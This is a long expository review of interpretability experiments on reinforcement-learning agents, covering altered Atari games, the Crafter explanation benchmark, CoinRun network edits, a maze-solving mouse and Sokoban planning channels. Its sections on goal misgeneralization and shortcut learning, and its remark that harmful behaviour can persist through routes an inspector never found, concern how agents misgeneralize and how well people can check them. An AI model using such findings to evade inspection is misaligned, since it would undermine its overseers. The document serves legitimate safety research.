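A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and runs from −21 to 21. Agents trained on the ordinary game with PPO, a standard algorithm, averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 in the altered game, where the opponent was frozen. Random play scored about −20, so these agents had kept some of their skill. Agents trained on the altered game from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game is playable. A few human players who had practised only on the ordinary game were poor at both versions, but they did no worse on the altered game (−12.2) than on the ordinary one (−13.7).

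The shortcut was also unnecessary. When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, their readable agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could play when the opponent was invisible. Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

These edits show that the agents depend on the opponent being visible and moving normally. One could further infer that the deep networks use the opponent's position to estimate the ball's height, but the decision tree that supports this inference belongs to a different kind of agent. A more direct test would place the opponent's paddle at chosen heights and check whether the agent's paddle follows.

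Greydanus and colleagues had read their Pong maps differently in 2018. Their agent beat the built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time, often with an unreturnable shot. From watching it play, they first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds after seeing the maps, in which the agent seemed to attend to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, "not even the ball". They concluded that it was exploiting a predictable game by performing a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

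The second half of that conclusion fits the later findings well. The first half is harder to accept, because other kinds of agent could produce the same map. The 2018 agent had a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent may have remembered where the ball was. It may also have been able to use either the ball or the opponent's paddle, so that blurring one changed little while the other remained clear. Hiding the opponent would help separate these explanations, since a memorised series of actions should still work. Atrey and colleagues list four claims about Pong from the 2018 paper, none of them supported by an experiment. The 2024 agents were also of a different type, so each account could be right about its own agents.

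### Easier games, lower scores

The Pong result might have been specific to that game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six types of deep agent, and several that work from lists or masks of objects, on 17 Atari games and about 30 variations. Most of the variations make the game easier or change only its appearance, which matters because a lower score in a harder game might reflect only the added difficulty.

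To check that the changes really were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues asked about 130 people to practise one of 15 games and then play a variation of it. People improved on 13 of the 15. Most of the deep agents, by contrast, lost most of their score on most of the variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six, lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games. The scores for Pong with the frozen opponent, and for Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, show how much the agents differed:

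| Agent | Pong | Pong, opponent frozen | Freeway | Freeway, all cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 32 | 0 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 |

The same causal model of Pong fits all six agents, yet when the opponent froze, the performance of five collapsed while IMPALA's hardly changed. IMPALA was the second-weakest of the six in ordinary Pong, so scores there would have been a poor guide to which agent to trust.

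Success on one edit also does not guarantee success on another. In another version of Freeway, where the cars stop at the edge of the screen, IMPALA's score fell from 33 to 11. C51, PPO and MDQN, which had failed in the version with stopped cars, scored between 34 and 40.

Agents that receive objects instead of pixels coped well with colour changes, as expected, but many still failed when the gameplay changed. The readable decision-tree agents lost the least performance, about 20 per cent overall. Sensible inputs therefore help, but an agent can still learn to combine them in a way that works only in the original game.

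In some games, a falling score does not show that an agent learned a shortcut, though Blüml and colleagues interpret the falling scores that way throughout. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her baby while monkeys attack her. Removing the monkeys and their coconuts cut every deep agent's score from thousands of points to under a hundred. But Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had found that punching monkeys earns more than rescuing the baby, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Without the monkeys, such an agent loses the source of the points it was trained to collect. Its failure to climb results from the reward and does not show that it relied on a misleading cue. The frozen opponent in Pong is a cleaner test, because the way to score stays the same and only the correlation changes.

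### Three agents in one world

The edits so far tested explanations one at a time, and a person had to think of each edit. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a benchmark for explanations that a language model writes about a separate policy. The benchmark uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and deals with monsters.

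Kim and colleagues trained three policies in Crafter with different *reward shaping*, meaning extra rewards or penalties that steer what an agent learns. One policy earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned it for a larger inventory, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. The explanation "It made a pickaxe because a pickaxe lets it mine stone" is true of Crafter whichever policy is playing. In one of the paper's examples, two policies take the same action in the same state for different reasons, and someone who knows only Crafter cannot tell the two policies apart.

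The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question such as "Why does the model not run away from monsters?" Scoring an explanation takes three steps:

1. A second language model derives five predictions from the explanation. Each consists of a claim, a change to the state, and the action that the policy should take after the change. For example, if the agent is supposedly collecting wood because it has none, the change might put six pieces of wood in its inventory.
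2. A program makes the change and runs the real policy on the new state.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match what the policy did.

Kim and colleagues call this score faithfulness, meaning faithfulness to behaviour. The language model generates the tests, but a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the policy's action. Kim and colleagues also had a language model rate the fluency of each explanation.

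| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness to behaviour | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Output of several explanation tools, with no language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Language model with a fixed sequence of planning, tools and drafting | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, then reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
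| The same, then testing its claims on the policy | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The plain output of the tools was the strongest method without claim checks, and also the least readable. The language models turned the same kind of evidence into excellent prose, but it predicted the policy no better. One of the tools, SHAP, computes approximate Shapley values. Kim and colleagues consider its output potentially noisy evidence that a language model can make sound authoritative.

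In the paper's own method, shown in the last row, the language model splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones, with up to three tests for each. It can edit the state and run the policy, or look for a small change that makes the policy choose a different action. For example, if the draft attributes an action to nearby iron, the model can remove the iron and see whether the action changes. The model then drops or rewrites the claims that fail.

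Kim and colleagues checked whether the improvement came simply from writing the answer a second time. Starting from identical drafts, they either tested the claims by running the policy or asked the language model to reconsider whether its own explanation sounded right. Explanations with tested claims scored 0.40 in this run, while reconsidered drafts scored 0.18, the same as the untouched drafts. Testing gave the better score in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

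The same paper shows that a benchmark can easily reward general knowledge instead. On three familiar data sets, about diabetes, reoffending and credit, explanations from a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for explanations whose claims had been tested and about 0.5 for guessing. The classifiers had learned roughly what anyone would expect, so an explanation could score well by describing the subject rather than the model. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each data set and retrained the classifiers. Explanations written without access to the classifier then scored lower, while tested explanations stayed at about 0.7. Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft test may have the same weakness.

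The Crafter score also has weaknesses. Each explanation is tested on its own claims, so one that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. The 0.46 score is useful for comparing methods under the same evaluator, but it is not the share of true statements in an explanation. With a smaller language model as the evaluator, the score for tested explanations fell to 0.28, though this was still the highest.

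The method and the score also use the same tool. If the method has already tried removing the iron and reports what happened, the evaluator can propose the same edit and succeed easily. In the experiments on the three data sets, Kim and colleagues gave less credit to predictions that copied an edit stated in the explanation, but they don't describe doing this for Crafter. They also acknowledge that they did not compare their method with one that makes as many extra queries to the policy without aiming them at particular claims. Such a comparison would show how much of the gain came from testing the claims and how much from seeing more of the policy's behaviour.

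## Experiments that changed the network's internals

Researchers can also edit the agent without changing the game, which directly tests whether its behaviour depends on a particular part of the network. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues edited the CoinRun agent in which they had found a direction that responds to coins.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Their agent had no memory and chose each action from a single picture. Its network had five convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns. Hilton and colleagues worked out how much each activation in the third of these layers contributed to the critic's estimate of future reward. If a is the list of activations in that layer and F is the rest of the network up to the estimate, the contribution of activation aᵢ is

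aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα.

To find the contribution of activation aᵢ, the method scales all the activations from zero to their real values and adds up the part of the change in the estimate that comes from aᵢ. These contributions sum exactly to F(a) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues then grouped the contributions into a few directions and labelled each direction by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. The labels included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

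These contributions concern the critic, but it is the actor that has to dodge the buzzsaws. To find out whether the actor used the same directions, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. If v is the buzzsaw direction, the edited network passes on

a − v (v · a) / ‖v‖²

instead of a, which removes the part of a that lies along v and keeps everything else. Each version then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels it failed, by cause.

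| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit raised failures from buzzsaws about 34-fold and hardly affected other failures, so the actor depends on that direction. A causal model of the game could not show this change, because buzzsaws are equally dangerous to the original and edited agents.

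As the last row shows, making the buzzsaws invisible in the game added 31.8 percentage points of failures, while editing the network added only 12.4, or 39 per cent of that. Repeating the network edit raised the figure to about 50 per cent, but Hilton and colleagues could not go further without damaging the agent's other abilities. They infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The direction they found is a real part of the mechanism, but anyone who assumed it was the whole mechanism would have expected two and a half times as many added failures. The researchers had to edit the game as well as the network to reveal the shortfall. An inspector who removed a harmful feature in this way would have the same problem, because the behaviour could continue through routes that nobody had found.

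Hilton and colleagues also found that the network's features were easier to interpret when the agent had trained on a larger number of different levels. In agents trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged 20 per cent of the features interpretable on average, and the agents completed about 63 per cent of new levels. For agents trained on 100,000 levels, these figures rose to 84 per cent and about 99 per cent. The judges could partly guess which agent they were looking at, so Hilton and colleagues call these results illustrative. If the pattern holds, mechanistic accounts will be hardest to obtain for the agents that generalise worst, which are the ones an inspector most needs to understand.

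In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then trained a second program, on levels with moved coins, to decide when to hand control to an expert. Given the raw picture, this program called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time with a coin present and never without one. Given the agent's second-to-last layer instead, it called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1 per cent) than without one (13.4 per cent), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent does not represent the coin at all. But they examined only one late layer, and Hilton and colleagues found their coin direction in a much earlier layer of a different network. The agent may have represented the coin in its early layers and lost that information before the actor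 chose a move.

### A surrogate for a mouse in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) presents both a behavioural surrogate and a partial mechanistic account of one agent, so the two can be compared. The agent is one of the maze-solving mice that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

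Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A logistic regression raised this to 82.4 per cent on held-out mazes, using only three distances:

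- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to fetch the cheese as each distance increased. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while removing either of the other distances lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

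In the surrogate, the straight-line distance to the cheese matters even once the number of steps is known, which is odd because walls block the straight line and only steps delay the reward. This suggests that the policy responds to how close the cheese looks, which a model of the maze would not reveal. Mini and colleagues are less confident about the effect of straight-line distance than about that of the number of steps, and it disappeared in some of the other mice, which had trained with larger or smaller cheese regions.

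A surrogate can also hide behaviour that its categories leave out. In an earlier forum post on the same network, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) admit that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and so dismissed other behaviour as exceptions. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. They came to think that its goals were richer than those two.

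### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels with 32,768 activations in total. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and saw by eye that 11 of the channels followed it. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere.

This is only a correlation, so they tested it by *activation resampling*, which replaces some of a network's activations with those it produced for another input:

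1. Run the network on maze B and save the activations of the 11 channels.
2. Run it on maze A, but overwrite those channels with the saved activations.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its action with the one it would otherwise have chosen.

Such swaps are also the basic test in causal abstraction. If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, overwriting them in maze A with their values from maze B should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are. If the cheese is in a different place in maze B, the mouse in maze A should act as if the cheese were in that place. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

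The 40 per cent figure need not be close to 100, because two cheese positions often call for the same move. But the 11 per cent should have been zero, so the channels must carry some other information too. Another measure, the average change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes, gives a less clear result:

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
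|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the position of the cheese changed, which supports the hypothesis, but 70 per cent of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. Turner and colleagues report that one of them had expected somewhat stronger results. They also note that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

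### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a square they had chosen. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path to the target and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse would make each correct move:

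P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. P is a per-move average, not the rate at which the mouse reaches the target. On a ten-step path, a P of 0.647 means a 1.3 per cent chance of following the path without a mistake, and a P of 0.695 means 2.6 per cent, though the mouse may still arrive after a detour.

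Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other routes that the researchers did not find, as with the buzzsaws. The edits also worked poorly for squares far from the path to the top-right corner, and some could not bring the mouse to the target square at all. This fits the surrogate, in which the mouse tends to ignore cheese far from the corner. The edits seem to change the network's representation of where the cheese is, and the rest of the network still determines whether the mouse goes there.

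Another experiment supports this reading. Turner and colleagues recorded the network's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the difference from the activations throughout the run. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect, although it should have strengthened the mouse's pursuit of the cheese if the difference represented how much the mouse wanted it. They suggest that subtracting the difference hides the cheese at one location, while adding it does nothing because the network already detects the cheese there. A difference recorded in one maze also worked in another if the cheese was in nearly the same place. But in a few mazes, the mouse did not behave the same way when the difference was subtracted as when the cheese was removed.

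A commenter on the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation rather than just its belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that redirecting the agent's motivation includes changing where it thinks the cheese is. That is a reasonable use of "motivation", but the distinction matters for safety. A mouse that avoided cheese would also need to represent the cheese's position, so finding that representation does not establish what the mouse is aiming at.

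*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a forum post from July 2023, looks for the cause of the wrong turns nearer the output. It describes channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, whose high values make the mouse go up. When the cheese was in its training region and the channel's values were high, the cheese was almost always up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of the mazes with high values, but the cheese was usually not in that direction. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40 to 52 per cent.

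This shows that the channel affects the mouse's choices. The change is not a general repair, because the test used mazes where going up is rarely useful. The experiment also doesn't explain why the channel becomes active on the way to the corner. A simple habit of going up is probably not the reason, because Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a maze where their mouse could either go up or make progress by going left, and it went left with 96 per cent probability.

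### Three accounts of one mouse

As in the corridor, an environment causal model can predict the mouse's choice only with the added premise that the mouse seeks the reward. It then predicts "cheese" in every maze, the guess that was right 71.4 per cent of the time. The surrogate was right 82.4 per cent of the time, so studying this mouse as well as its environment improved accuracy by 11 percentage points.

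The accounts also differ in what they predict when someone edits the network:

| Account | New maze, cheese far from the corner | Same maze, channel 55 edited |
|---|---|---|
| Environment causal model, assuming the mouse seeks reward | Goes to the cheese | No change |
| Behavioural surrogate | More likely to ignore the cheese | No change |
| Mechanistic account | The 11 channels follow the cheese, but do not settle whether the mouse goes to it | Often goes towards the edited position, especially near the path to the corner |

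For an ordinary new maze, the surrogate gives the more useful forecast, though running the mouse in that maze would be better still. Brown and Young predicted their maze agents' preferences from training history alone, so forecasting a choice does not always require looking inside the network.

Mini and colleagues used the mechanistic account to redirect the mouse without retraining it or changing the maze. The account also helps to determine whether a mouse that heads for the corner has failed to detect the cheese or has detected it and gone elsewhere, which moving the cheese does not settle. The channels followed the cheese around the maze, including to places that the mouse tends to ignore, so it is more likely that the mouse detected the cheese. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers judged the tracking by eye.

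### Effects that the edit creates

An edit can change an agent's behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use. For example, a layer might have two activations, p and q. The value of p is 1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, but no later layer uses it. The value of q is always 0 in normal operation, but a later layer uses it, and an edit that made q negative would turn the agent left.

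Copying the whole layer from a run with the cheese on the left changes (p, q) from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The agent's action stays the same, which correctly shows that this layer does not pass on the cheese's position. If a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the activations become (0, −1) and the agent turns left. The edit itself created this connection between the cheese's position and the action, but the result makes it look as if the researcher has found the direction that carries the position to the action.

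*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case of this kind that Makelov and colleagues found in a language model. Changing one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 per cent, while replacing the activations of the whole layer changed it by only 8 per cent. A larger effect from part of a layer than from the whole is suspicious, and it is easy to check for.

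Researchers still dispute how common the problem is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range the network produces naturally. This can be harmless, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to test methods for detecting the harmful cases. It adds hidden pathways to real models, so that researchers know which interventions have triggered them. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts.

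In the maze, resampling is better evidence of how the network normally works than setting an activation to +5.5, because the mouse's own network produced every value the researchers copied in. The copied channels still come from a different maze than the rest of the activations, and that combination may never occur naturally. The +5.5 edit shows that researchers can steer the mouse through channel 55, but not that the mouse normally uses that channel to steer.

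### More targets and larger networks

Later work suggests that a mechanism found in one agent may not exist in another. Researchers extended the maze study to Heist, a game from the same family. In Heist, the agent collects a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels of activation, and the researchers did not find a separate set of channels for each target.

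This agent went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time in a maze with no locks and one target in each of four arms. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first in 94 per cent of runs. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key first in only 52 per cent. Activations in this network normally rise as the agent collects its targets, so adding a constant may imitate a later stage of the game. The researchers caution that the addition may also work through a different pathway. Their better evidence is that the agent reliably avoided chosen regions after they set the activations for those regions to zero, a value within the normal range.

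Removing activations is a less precise test. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained game-playing agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. The next layer came to rely on few neurons, between 1 and 11 in Pong and between 19 and 26 in Breakout. Removing the active neurons reduced the agents to random play in four games. Like Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, this shows that the network depends on the neurons but doesn't show what they represent. If they are the only ones active in their layer, removing them leaves later layers with almost no information about the screen, so any agent would fail.

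The number of neurons also depended on the random seed. Three Pong agents trained the same way ended up with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons. The agent with 5 levelled off at a score of 14, while the others passed 18.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learned from demonstrations. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They gave a direction a name, such as "the gripper will close next", only if that description was true at least 90 per cent of the time when the direction was active. The name then had to meet the same standard in episodes that had not been used to choose it.

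Ahmed and colleagues then held single directions at high values while a simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, one of the policies they tested, this worked for 12 of 14 directions named after movements. For those 12, the share of steps in which the arm made the named movement rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Random directions had little effect.

In π0.5, the robot policy that had sometimes reached for a moved object, strengthening the internal direction named for movement along +x cut the share of steps with +x movement from 0.36 to 0.06. The arm moved along the right axis but the wrong way. Although the name accurately described when the direction was active, only the intervention could reveal that it was a wrong guide to what strengthening the direction would do.

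Ahmed and colleagues use the named directions to diagnose failures that look the same from outside. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the direction for closing is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, their method classifies the failure as closing too early.

The diagnoses are much less reliable than the steering. They were right about the type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their named concepts covering only a limited set of stages. An inactive direction also does not prove that the policy failed to represent something. The CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after Hilton and colleagues removed its buzzsaw direction, and a robot policy could likewise represent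 a nearby bowl in activations that nobody has named.

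## Agents that plan: comparing the internal model with the real environment

The cheese channels in the maze network track the cheese's current position. A network could also predict what will happen if the agent acts, and the policy would then contain part of the environment's dynamics. The theorems about competent agents left open whether a network contains a world model as a working part, but researchers have found parts of one in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. This internal model only partly matches the real game, so someone who explained the network by the rules of Sokoban would get some of its behaviour wrong.

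### A puzzle with irreversible moves

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The standard training levels have four boxes on a floor of 8 by 8 squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, if that square is free. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner can never be moved again, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The player receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target, and 10 for finishing the level.

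In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) on this game with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, without a model of the game or a search procedure. The version later researchers studied has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the board. This version updates all its layers three times before every move and carries their contents over to the next move, which gives it a memory.

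After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent of the ordinary test levels. It also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour like this, regardless of the network's internal computation. But many learned habits together might produce the same behaviour, so their results could not show whether the network computes a plan.

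### Reading plans with linear probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC they trained. If the network plans, its activations at a square should contain information about what will happen there later. They tested whether the activations contain the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

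A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact like this off a network's activations. If g is the list of 32 activations at a square, the probe gives each answer k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. The weights wₖ come from recorded games. The probe has only 160 of them, so it can do little computing of its own. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the board itself instead of the activations, and these did far worse. The network had therefore worked out something about the future that a probe could not get from the board.

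Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows on the board, and these mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network kept computing. In some levels the arrows first showed a short route that would have made the level unsolvable, then changed to a longer one that worked.

These results meet the information condition from the corridor example, but not the use condition. To test use, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route. On the long route they edited a single square, the first, by adding the vector for the direction they wanted:

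g′ = g + wₖ.

An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to the same size.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route: trained probe | Random probe | Route of a box: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

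The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and some worked far better than others, so the 56 per cent result is less impressive than it would seem without this control. The results for the third layer are much stronger. The edit marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest itself, which a set of learned habits would be unlikely to do. However, the levels were easy, and the 200 of each type came from only 25 designs, rotated and reflected.

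Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar probes on their own DRC, using difficult benchmark levels. They measured prediction with the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe. Their probe for box directions scored 86.4, and edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Their probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3, but edits based on it worked in only 7.1 per cent. A probe can therefore predict an agent's moves quite well from activations that have little influence on them.

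### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the same network more simply, without using probes. Many of the network's channels stand for a single direction. When a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will later push a box to the right from there. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups, then edited the channels in 10,000 recorded situations to see whether they could make the agent take a different action of their choosing.

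| Group | Channels | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future moves of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 | not reported |
| Next action, marked at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not reported |
| No label | 21 | not reported |

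The first three groups make up the 59 *path channels*. Some are short-term channels, which hold moves due within about ten steps, and others are long-term channels, which hold later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over, and then moves to a short-term one.

The paths come from the network's *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a new value for each square from the values at nearby squares. Taufeeque and colleagues read the following procedure from the weights:

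1. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and start short pieces of path at the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these pieces. A forward kernel copies a value in the "box right" channel one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Weaker kernels pass the value to the channel for another direction, so that a path can turn.
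3. Walls and other obstacles receive negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and weaken the moves that led there.
4. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, until only the strongest is left.

Other kernels copy the box's path into the agent's channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push the box. The next-action channels then pick out the immediate move.

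The second and third steps reflect the rules of Sokoban. The forward kernel moves a box by one square, as a push does in the game. A path that runs into a wall loses strength, which matches the rule that a box cannot enter a wall. Training was model-free, so these parts of a transition model developed only because they helped the agent collect reward.

### A small board by hand

A simplified version shows how pruning can change a decision. The agent can walk on the open floor to the left of column a and above row 1 on the board below. To keep the example short, the box can move only right or down.

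| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box | | | wall |
| 2 | wall | | wall | wall |
| 3 | wall | | wall | wall |
| 4 | wall | | wall | wall |
| 5 | wall | target | wall | wall |

The solution is one push to the right and four pushes down. The important decision is at b1, where the agent could instead push the box further right into a dead end.

In this example, a path keeps 0.8 of its strength for every square it continues straight, and 0.2 when it turns. These numbers are made up, but the real kernels also favour straight lines. "Right" starts at a1 with a value of 1. "Down" starts at b4 with a value of 1, because a push down from b4 puts the box on the target.

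| Step | What reaches b1 | Right at b1 | Down at b1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The path from the box | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | The path from the target, with strength 0.8³ = 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 5 | The negative value from the wall, with strength −0.8² = −0.64 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

At step 3, "right" is still the leading direction at b1. By then the path from the box has reached the wall at d1, which has a value of −1. By step 5, that negative value has travelled back to b1 and reduced "right" to 0.16. Competition then removes "right", and the remaining path is the solution.

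An environment causal model of this board would show that both pushes from b1 are possible and that only one leads to reward. It contains none of the values in the table, and it does not explain why an agent that had to move after three steps would push the box into the dead end.

### Erasing and editing the plan

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues set chosen channels' previous values to zero before each update and let the network recompute them from the current picture and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels does not explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

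The test concerns only memory. The network still needs the other 37 channels, because they include the eight that pass on the next action. The network can recompute those eight from the plan at every step, so losing their past values has little effect.

In the earlier table, the 99.7 per cent success rate for edits to the last channels before the output shows that these channels carry the chosen action, but it is little evidence of planning. The 86.3 per cent for box pushes is more informative, but the 2024 probe reached 82.5 per cent when the researchers likewise accepted any alternative direction that worked, so reading channels directly was only slightly better. For the agent's own moves, the improvement was large, from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to cases where the agent was pushing a box, because the box channels then determine its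 move.

In their most direct test of the internal rules, they changed the network's negative values near one wall of a 20 by 20 board to positive ones. The wall was still in the picture and still blocked boxes, but the network now planned a path straight through it. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when a negative value was about to weaken a neighbouring piece of path. The edit preserved the path in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. Negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, including in the competition between directions. The edit clearly separates the two accounts because it changed the network's rule about walls without changing the game's.

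Taufeeque and colleagues' description is incomplete because they found no meaning for 21 channels, more than a fifth of the total. They also tried to reproduce each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. The average correlation was 40 per cent for the unlabelled channels and only 48 per cent for the combined path channels, so some of the labels are rough.

This training seems to usually produce the same structure. In each of four networks trained from other random seeds, an automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels and similar extension kernels. Most of the networks, though not clearly all, also had the pattern of competition. This is better evidence of stability than there is for the maze agents whose preferences changed with the seed. But the check relied on predictions and weights, and did not repeat the erasures and edits.

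### Same rules, different computation

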